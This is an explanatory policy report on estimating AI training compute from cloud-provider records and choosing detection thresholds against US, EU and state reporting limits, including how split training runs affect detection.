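# Compute and bandwidth thresholds for detecting AI training in the cloud

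## Training compute and what a cloud provider can measure

Some AI laws set a compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations such as 10^26, and impose duties on developers who use more than that to train a model. The reasoning is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Because developers are responsible for reporting their own training runs, a regulator who wants to find unreported runs needs another source of information. An obvious candidate is the cloud provider, the company that rents out the AI chips.

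The legal figure refers to the computation used to produce a finished model. A cloud provider normally cannot see the model, but it knows which machines a customer rented and for how long, how much power they drew, and how much data passed between them. Any detection scheme has to estimate training compute from those records.

Legal thresholds are set in training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines as the total number of operations required to train a model. An operation (OP, or FLOP for floating-point numbers) is one arithmetic step on a chip, typically a multiplication or an addition. Throughput, which is easily confused with this total, is the number of operations performed per second (OP/s). The paper gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a peak throughput of 3.12 × 10^14 OP/s. At that rate, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations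 in a week and would need a little over 10,000 years to reach 10^26, which is why large training runs use thousands of chips at once.

Which computation counts toward the training total is partly a legal choice. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they later threw away. They may leave out model evaluations, failed experiments and the recomputation of intermediate results that the software had discarded to save memory. A cloud provider can't see these distinctions from outside. A chip running a failed experiment, for example, looks much like one training the final model. The provider's total can therefore differ from the legal total even if its measurements are perfect.

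### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out the derivation. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token the model makes a forward pass, which costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

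training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak throughput that a workload achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Olmo 3.1, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, can serve as an example for both. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, the model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6.1 trillion tokens. The parameter-based estimate is therefore 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 6.1 × 10^12, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

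For the same run, the guide lists 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips and about 1.376 million chip-hours, which comes to 56 days. An H100 has a peak throughput of 9.89 × 10^14 OP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. From its billing records, a provider can multiply chips, peak throughput and time to get 4.9 × 10^24 operations, but it also needs the utilisation to estimate how many were performed. Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%, which gives between 1.0 × 10^24 and 2.9 × 10^24 operations. Only someone who already knows the number of parameters and tokens can calculate that utilisation was about 24%, assuming that all the listed hours went into those tokens.

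A provider cannot use the parameter-based formula because both of its inputs are in the customer's code and data. Partial information would not help much either. Many current models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), and only the active parameters belong in the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of a Chinese model family, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. With the active parameter count, the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations. An outsider who inferred the model's full size from the memory it occupied, and used that instead, would get 3.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times too much.

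The formula works well for those who have the inputs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. But the formula omits computation that grows with the length of the texts, so it is less reliable for training on very long ones.

The weak point of the hardware-based estimate is utilisation, which can vary enough that two customers with identical invoices have done quite different amounts of useful training. Recent measurements suggest that a provider should be wary of assuming a standard figure. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilisation of 21% and a peak of 31% for a language model trained mostly on A100s. The European Commission assumes 50% in the worked examples in its guidelines, which ask developers for estimates accurate to within 30%. Applied to EngGPT2, that assumption would overstate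 the training compute by a factor of about 2.4. Utilisation also depends on the model's design. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 101 training runs of small models on H100s, in which mean utilisation fell from 35.7% with a single expert to 22.0% with 32.

The estimate also depends on numerical precision, because chips calculate roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends counting all operations equally whatever their precision, so the provider has to know which peak speed applies. When formats are mixed and the chip's records cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format and accepting that the estimate may be too high.

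### Why training needs communication between chips

A cloud provider can calculate how much computation a customer used from the number of chips and hours, but not what the computation was for. The traffic between chips is more informative about its purpose because of how developers divide a training run across chips.

The simplest way to split training across chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or each group of chips if the model is too large for one, holds a complete copy of the model. Each copy processes a different batch of text and computes gradients, the numbers used to determine the direction and size of each parameter's adjustment. The copies then exchange and sum their gradients so that they all apply the same adjustment. Without this exchange, the copies would become different models, each trained on only a fraction of the data.

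Each parameter has its own gradient, so the volume of data grows with the model. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) puts it on the order of the model's size after each batch. For the 1.6-trillion-parameter model in *DeepSeek-V4*, a full set of gradients at two bytes each would fill about 3.2 terabytes. The developers reduced most of their gradients to two bytes each to halve this traffic.

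Large runs also split the model across chips. Some chips hold the early layers and others the later ones, or several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer. These chips must exchange intermediate results during every forward and backward pass, which requires even faster links. Developers usually combine the methods, placing the chips that exchange the most data in the same server and exchanging gradients across the wider cluster.

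Inference, the running of a trained model to produce outputs, leaves the parameters fixed, so there are no gradients to synchronise. A company can run a thousand copies of a model in a thousand places, each serving its own users, and the copies don't need to communicate. If a model is too big for one chip, the chips that hold a single copy must exchange data, but that traffic stays inside a small group. This is why Erben and colleagues regard very large connected clusters as useful mainly for training.

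Under the European guidelines, some inference counts towards training compute. When a developer uses one model to write training texts for another, the operations used to generate those texts count if the texts are not publicly accessible. This inference involves no gradients, so a provider who looked only for gradient exchange would miss it.

### What providers hold, and what they cannot see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the main account of what cloud providers know about their customers' workloads. It draws on public documents, the privacy policies of large and small providers, and conversations with companies, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. It sorts what providers know into five levels.

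| Information | Examples | Collection as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment data, IP addresses | Providers already collect it, though customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Providers already collect them, and customers can hardly alter them |
| Cluster-level measurements | Power consumption, traffic between servers | Providers already collect them to monitor and maintain the equipment |
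| Node-level measurements | Utilisation of chips and of their memory bandwidth | Some providers collect them, using existing tools |
| Workload contents | Code, data, training settings | Providers do not collect them and typically cannot inspect them |

A node here is one server, usually with several AI chips. The model's weights, or parameters, are part of the customer's data, which stays private.

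Billing records are the most trustworthy but also the least specific. A provider can use them to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, which is the peak throughput of the rented chips multiplied by the rental time and an assumed utilisation. Assuming full utilisation gives a firm upper limit on the computation the customer could have done on those machines. It does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained ten small ones, or trained nothing and served users. Heim and colleagues' example also shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. They write that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Using the H100's 16-bit peak throughput, however, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10^26. A provider that investigated only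 customers renting at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss some who could exceed 10^26 operations.

A provider can narrow its estimate of training compute by taking measurements from the machines. Chips contain counters that record the instructions they execute, and a provider without access to those can use power draw and network traffic instead. Power draw is an imperfect guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Combining signals seems to help. A forum post, *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, describes an estimator that uses only power draw, memory bandwidth utilisation and traffic between chips. The estimator was calibrated on sample training workloads covering 88 configurations and had a median error of 10.4% on workloads held back for testing. That is far better than guessing a utilisation between 20% and 60%, but it requires measurements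 that only some providers were collecting in 2024. Instruction counters are also biased, because they include recomputed intermediate results that the European guidelines allow developers to leave out.

Later literature does not establish whether provider practice has changed since then. Erben and colleagues (2025) and Seferis and Fist (2026) both rely on the 2024 study for what providers can observe, and neither adds a new survey. Seferis and Fist note that the sharing of workload information between providers, or with a central regulator, was still only partly in place. It seems safest to treat the table as a description of early 2024. Tools for measuring chip utilisation existed then, so providers may well have started collecting this data more widely, but nobody has documented it.

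Heim and colleagues think confidential computing could offer a way around the privacy barrier. It uses protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove a specific fact about a workload without revealing anything else. Such proofs had not yet been fully validated in commercial use. Some leading developers also run their own data centres or have close ties to the company that does. In those cases the provider is hardly independent, and better measurement would not fix that.

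### Reporting limits and detection thresholds

The reporting limit and the detection threshold should be separate numbers, because the legal figure is exact and the provider's estimate is rough. A reporting limit is the level, set in a law or rule, above which a developer has to report. A detection threshold is the level at which a provider or regulator flags a workload for a closer look. Crossing a detection threshold is not illegal, and most customers who cross one may have nothing to report.

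Seferis and Fist suggest a detection threshold of 10^24 operations where the reporting limit is 10^26. Their main reason is structuring, in which a customer splits a large run into pieces that each stay below the limit. Uncertainty about utilisation would justify some gap between the threshold and the limit even if every customer were honest. The Olmo run used roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about a hundredth of the reporting limit but still over the detection threshold. A provider who had only the billing records and assumed 20% utilisation would estimate that the run was just under the threshold.

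Total compute is one of four quantities for which Seferis and Fist propose a threshold:

- **C**, total compute: the number of operations in a workload, or in several workloads that may belong together.
- **R**, throughput: the rate at which those operations take place, in OP/s.
- **B**, inter-node bandwidth: the capacity of the links between a workload's servers, in gigabytes per second.
- **D**, data exchange: the amount of data that separate workloads running in parallel pass to each other, in gigabytes.

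## The legal limits that detection is calibrated against

Anyone choosing a detection threshold has to decide which legal limit it is meant to enforce. Laws in force in December 2026 include reporting limits of 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A detection threshold of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the first limit and a hundredth of the second. A recent US rule adds a third kind of limit, which applies to computing capacity instead of models.

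### The US executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that later US laws have kept. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to report planned training as well as training already under way. Reports also had to describe who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests.

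The order set a separate limit for hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, even if they never trained a model on it. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify a precision, so this is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or half as many at 8-bit. At that maximum rate, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

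The order told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks. Until the department defined such models, a training run counted only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met all three hardware conditions.

All of these numbers were provisional. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace them and update the replacements regularly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had completed a final rule.

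### Two proposals from the Commerce Department

The department did publish two proposals in 2024. The first, in January, would have required US cloud providers to run customer identification programmes, collecting and verifying the details of foreign customers. The executive order had already listed the kind of information to be required from foreign resellers of US cloud services: name and address, source of payment, email and telephone contacts, and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times. The proposal would also have required providers to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days if the model could aid malicious cyber activity.

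A provider reading the January proposal could work out whom to identify but not how large a training run had to be before it was reportable. The proposal referred to models that met the technical conditions for a "dual-use foundation model" or had other technical parameters of concern, and the department was to publish those conditions later.

The second proposal, in the Federal Register (2024) of 11 September, was much more precise. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls. Each quarter, companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster above 10^20 OP/s, that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

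BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matches the usual formula for training compute. Companies had to give a cluster's maximum speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. BIS raised the network condition from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would exempt clusters with slower links. But it no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre, so two buildings with a fast enough connection could count as one cluster.

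BIS gave few reasons for these numbers. It took 10^26 and 10^20 from the executive order and did not explain the change to 300 Gbit/s. It came closest to defending 10^26 in an assessment of the burden on small businesses, where it noted that the limit exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to be above the limits, all of them well resourced, and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. This supports the view that complying would be a small burden, but it is not evidence that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations.

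### The European Union

The EU AI Act has a limit ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. If the total compute used to train a general-purpose model exceeds this, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the limit or learning that it will. According to the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, since runs of that size are planned in advance. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

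A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it thinks poses such a risk.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers of these models must document them and have a copyright policy, but they don't have to notify anyone merely for passing 10^23.

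Under another rule in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with the duties that follow, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For DeepSeek-V4, which took roughly 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a third is about 3.2 × 10^24. A company that doesn't know the original figure uses a third of the relevant limit instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A detection threshold of 10^24 would catch a modification that used 3.3 × 10^24 operations, but it is about thirty times too high to catch one that used 3.3 × 10^22.

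### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have adopted 10^26 as their limit. Only California's law, SB 53, is already in force. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

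Under all three laws, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, but the heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York had originally planned to use spending of more than $100 million on computation as its test, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared with California's approach. The 2026 amendment replaced it with the revenue test.

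A developer that passes 10^26 in these states does not have to announce the training run. Under the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, it must instead publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must cover such things as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but need not include training compute. The developer must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

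New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its owners and its contacts. Developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A regulator could therefore check whether a company running a very large workload had filed a statement, but not whether it had declared a particular run, because the statement does not list runs.

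Under the RAISE Act, a start-up with little revenue can be a frontier developer if it has raised enough money to rent the chips, and it then has to publish transparency reports. But the section on civil penalties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, mentions only large frontier developers. The regulator is less likely to know about such a start-up already than about most other companies a detection scheme might find.

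The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would also apply only to developers training models above 10^26 operations. The original text would have barred states from adding new obligations in several areas. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors published an outline in November that would let stricter state laws survive. The threshold would be 10^26 operations in both versions.

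### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The newest US limit addresses a gap in export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to such data centres once the rented capacity passes a certain level. The rule covers renters with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country on a US list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

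National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 at 16-bit precision has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing a TechCrunch report.

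Together, 750 H100s have a peak 16-bit throughput of about 7.4 × 10^17 OP/s, less than a hundredth of the cluster limit in the 2023 order. At 40% utilisation they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about 39 days to perform 10^24. The figure of 750 is low even by the standards of export control. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

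The BIS limit applies to a customer's capacity in a single data centre or across "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads, with no minimum network speed. Three years earlier, the executive order had counted only machines in one building with fast connections. A provider now has to count capacity across linked data centres, at least for these customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). BIS never enforced this requirement, and the November rule formally rescinds it. The current US export limit therefore applies to access to computing capacity and sets no threshold for the computation used to train a model.

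The November rule relies heavily on customer identification. Chip exporters must find out whether a foreign data centre's customers belong, directly or indirectly, to companies from the listed countries. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS had taken a similar approach in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Applicants had to describe the buyer's customer checks and list intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

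For most purposes, a data centre needs to know who its customers are and how many chips they can use. But two provisions depend on what customers do with the chips. Capacity used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt. And Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also needed when a customer uses the capacity to train or supply models for a company from a listed country, even if the customer is from elsewhere. To apply either provision, a data centre would have to rely on the customer's word or on indirect evidence such as network traffic.

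The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the authority to regulate it now. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the matter by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but it has not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

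Congress may reach a similar result by another route. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. The act's updated version would ban all remote access from China to the most advanced chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

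### The limits side by side

| Rule | Limit | Who must act, and when | In force in December 2026? | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Models: 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data. Clusters: 10^20 OP/s with links over 100 Gbit/s | Developers and cluster owners, including for planned activity | No, revoked January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce, while it was in force |
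| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | No number | Cloud providers, within 15 days, about foreign customers | No | Commerce Department |
| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Training runs: 10^26. Clusters: 10^20 OP/s with links over 300 Gbit/s | Developers and cluster owners, every quarter, for the next six months | No | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers, within two weeks | Yes | European Commission, by delegated act |
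| EU guidelines | 10^23 for general-purpose models; one third of the original for modified models | Developers and companies that modify models; no notice for passing 10^23 alone | Yes, as non-binding guidance | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including fine-tuning | Developers, on release and after incidents | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
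| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, including fine-tuning | Developers, on release and after incidents; large ones also file a statement beforehand | No, begins 1 January 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Developers; large ones also need a yearly audit | No, begins 1 January 2027 | Legislature |
| BIS remote access rule | 12,000,000 TPP, about 750 H100s | Chip exporters and data centre operators, before supplying the capacity | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | BIS |

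How quickly a detection threshold may go out of date depends partly on who can change the legal limit behind it. The Commission can amend the 10^25 limit without new legislation, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. BIS has even more freedom, because it can rewrite its own rule and can tell an individual company that it needs a licence because of the risk of a particular transaction. The three states wrote their limits into statute. New York's office can recommend updates in its annual reports from 2028, but changing the limit would presumably take another vote.

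### Where the limits and a provider's records diverge

The first difficulty for a provider is that a training run can exceed the limit for models on a cluster that is below the limit for clusters. About 38,000 H100s are enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, but their theoretical maximum is only 3.8 × 10^19 OP/s at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit, which is below the cluster limit in the executive order. The developer would have had to report the model, but nobody would have had to report the cluster. The provisional test for foreign cloud customers required a run to exceed both limits, so the provider would not have had to report the run either. Conversely, a company with 150,000 H100s would be above the cluster limit even if it used them only to answer users' questions.

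Most of the duties also fall on developers, who know how many operations they used, rather than on cloud providers, who could check. Under the RAISE Act a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company that rents out the machines has done neither, so the Act's reporting duties would not require it to tell the state if it noticed a customer's run passing 10^26 operations. The BIS rule is the only measure in the table that is in force and places duties directly on data centre operators, and it concerns access by companies from certain countries. A general scheme for finding unreported training would therefore have to be voluntary or rest on a new law.

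The RAISE Act's definition of a "person" includes a group of people or organisations "acting in concert". If several companies cooperated on one model through separate cloud accounts, the state could argue that their computation should be added together. A provider could then reasonably check for links between accounts as well as how much computation each one uses.

Training after the main run also makes the limits harder to apply. Developers usually fine-tune the model for particular tasks or styles of answer, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. California and New York count all of this towards 10^26 operations. The executive order referred to the computation used to train a model and did not mention fine-tuning. The September 2024 proposal defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but applied the limit to a "training run".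 Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning six months later. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the limit in California. Under the 2024 proposal, it would have been over the limit only if BIS considered the two stages a single run.

The state laws also differ from the EU's on fine-tuning by a second company. In New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the limit. On a natural reading, a company that lightly modifies someone else's 10^26 model does not qualify. The EU rule applies if the modification took more than a third of the computation used for the original model. A cloud provider watching the second company would therefore need to know which model that company started from to tell whether the EU rule applied.

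The compute that counts toward a legal threshold may come from several jobs over many months. A provider that assesses each job separately and then discards its records will underestimate that total even for an honest customer, let alone for one that deliberately splits its workloads to stay under the threshold.

### How the limits compare with the largest training runs

When the executive order appeared, no model was known to have been trained with as many as 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, about 5 × 10^25. The limit was therefore roughly twice the size of that year's largest run.

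The largest training runs soon passed the US limit of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. Estimates for 2026 are less certain because the leading US companies rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI has found that the largest runs grew by a factor of four to five each year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run in December 2026 would be around 4 × 10^27, forty times the US limit. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but it seems very unlikely that the largest runs have fallen back below 10^26.

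A training run just under the legal limit of 10^26 operations could have been the largest in the world in 2023, but in 2026 it would be a small fraction of the size of the largest. Finding it means looking among the many developers who are some way behind the leaders. The largest runs are probably the easiest to find, because they need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and the companies behind them are well known. A detection threshold matters most for runs just above 10^26 by less prominent companies, which are harder to find.

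A small training run can still produce a capable model. DeepSeek-V4 is among the more capable open models of 2026, but its main training compute, estimated with the formula, is a tenth of the US limit and slightly below the EU limit.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

DeepSeek-V4 also illustrates the main objection to all of these limits: training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods often let smaller models outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when in use, which adds nothing to its training compute. According to Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 probably took less training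 compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but did better on most tests.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this, but argue that compute should act as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Other methods, such as capability tests, would then determine what the developer has to do. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it fairly easily. The EU has partly adopted this approach by letting developers contest the presumption of systemic risk, but the state laws treat any model above 10^26 as a frontier model regardless of test results.

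The reply is convincing for detection, because a cloud provider can't run capability tests on a customer's model, but it is weaker as a defence of any fixed threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 using around 4 × 10^24. The study's range of 5 to 14 months per halving puts the figure between 5 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25.

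The people who can revise the limits therefore have two conflicting reasons to do so. To cover only a handful of leading companies, they would have to raise the limit as training runs grow. BIS seemed to have this aim in mind in 2024, when it wrote that updates might limit how many more companies its rule affected. Covering every model with a certain level of capability would instead require lowering the limit as methods improve. If a regulator lowered it from 10^26 to 4 × 10^24, a detection threshold of 10^24 would be only four times below it.

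## Total compute and the margin for split workloads

A provider that sets its detection threshold at the reporting limit of 10^26 operations per workload would miss training runs that a customer had divided. Suppose a developer trains a model in four stages of 3 × 10^25 operations, each starting from the weights saved at the end of the previous one. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but each stage is only 30% of the threshold. The developer could run the stages under four accounts, in four quarters or with four providers, and the records would contain only medium-sized jobs.

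California and New York count every stage toward one total, so splitting a run doesn't change what a developer has to disclose, but it does make the run harder for anyone else to find. Seferis and Fist therefore want the threshold for total compute, C, to be far enough below the limit that a provider would notice the separate parts of a split run.

### The comparison with bank deposits

The term "structuring" comes from banking. US banks must report to the government when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one day, so two deposits of $6,000 in one afternoon lead to a report. Some customers responded by spreading their deposits over several days or accounts. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is now a crime in the US, even if the money was honestly earned.

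Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose a scheme for cloud companies modeled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They note that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirement from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reporting, and customers became more evasive. Seferis and Fist cite no known case of compute structuring, but the banking history suggests that this is weak evidence about what developers would do once a regulator started checking.

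The comparison with banks fails in several ways. A bank adds up one day's transactions, while a training run lasts months, so a cloud provider has to keep and add up its records over a much longer period. Seferis and Fist allow for runs of up to about 18 months. Cash is also easy to count, whereas a provider's estimate of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two or three.

A more basic difference is that money adds up regardless of what it is for. Ten deposits of $9,000 come to $90,000, but ten training jobs of 10^25 operations produce one model of 10^26 only if the jobs passed their results to one another. Otherwise, the customer has ten smaller models, none near the US limit. A provider that adds up all of a customer's compute will therefore get totals that no single model has reached. But passing results from one job to the next means moving a lot of data, which a provider can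 measure.

Unlike banking law, the AI laws now in force have no separate offence of splitting a run. A developer who splits one breaks a reporting rule only if the total passes the limit and the developer fails to make the required disclosure. The nearest equivalent to the banking offence is in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would forbid countries to break up or reassign groups of chips to keep them below the size at which registration is compulsory.

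Banks also check far more people than cloud providers would. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) cite an estimate that financial companies in the US and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022. They expected a scheme for cloud providers to cost far less, because so few customers would come near 10^26 operations. That is a good argument for a threshold of 10^26, but it weakens as the threshold falls.

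### From the limit to the threshold

The aggregation margin is the reporting limit divided by C. If every piece of a divided run stays below C, then *n* pieces add up to less than *n* × C. To reach the limit without any piece crossing the threshold, a developer therefore needs

number of pieces > reporting limit ÷ C

With Seferis and Fist's C of 10^24 and the US limit of 10^26, the margin is 100, so a run that reaches the limit would have to be split into at least 101 pieces for none to be flagged. For the EU's limit of 10^25, the margin is 10 and 11 pieces would be enough, and for its limit of 3.3 × 10^24 for some modified models, four would be enough.

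Seferis and Fist use the letter C for two different numbers. For a single workload, C is 10^24 operations, which the provider uses to help decide whether the workload might be training. When the provider adds workloads together, C is the legal limit. Here, C always means the lower number, 10^24. A workload of 2 × 10^24 operations would not by itself lead to an inspection on grounds of total compute, but the provider would include it in the sum. The provider would leave out a workload of 5 × 10^23 operations unless its throughput or bandwidth was high enough to flag it.

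A provider needs to convert C into a unit it bills for, such as H100-hours. 10^24 operations take about 280,000 H100-hours at the theoretical 16-bit peak and about 700,000 at a more realistic utilisation of 40%. The latter is roughly 1,000 H100s running for a month. At the $5 per H100-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in late 2023, the run would cost $3.5 million.

Those figures suggest a practical argument for 10^24 that Seferis and Fist do not make. Heim and Egan wrote that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. At 40% utilisation, 512 H100s need about 57 days to perform 10^24 operations. A customer who reached the threshold within two months would therefore usually have had to negotiate already, and the provider could have asked what the chips were for. But chips were unusually scarce in 2023, and customers may be able to rent that many without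 negotiating when supply is better.

The table shows what a provider would gain and lose by choosing a C ten times higher or lower.

| C | Fewest unflagged pieces, US limit (10^26) | Fewest unflagged pieces, EU limit (10^25) | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | H100s needed to reach C in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (US margin 10) | 11 | 2 | 7 million | 9,800 |
| 10^24 (US margin 100) | 101 | 11 | 700,000 | 980 |
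| 10^23 (US margin 1,000) | 1,001 | 101 | 70,000 | 98 |

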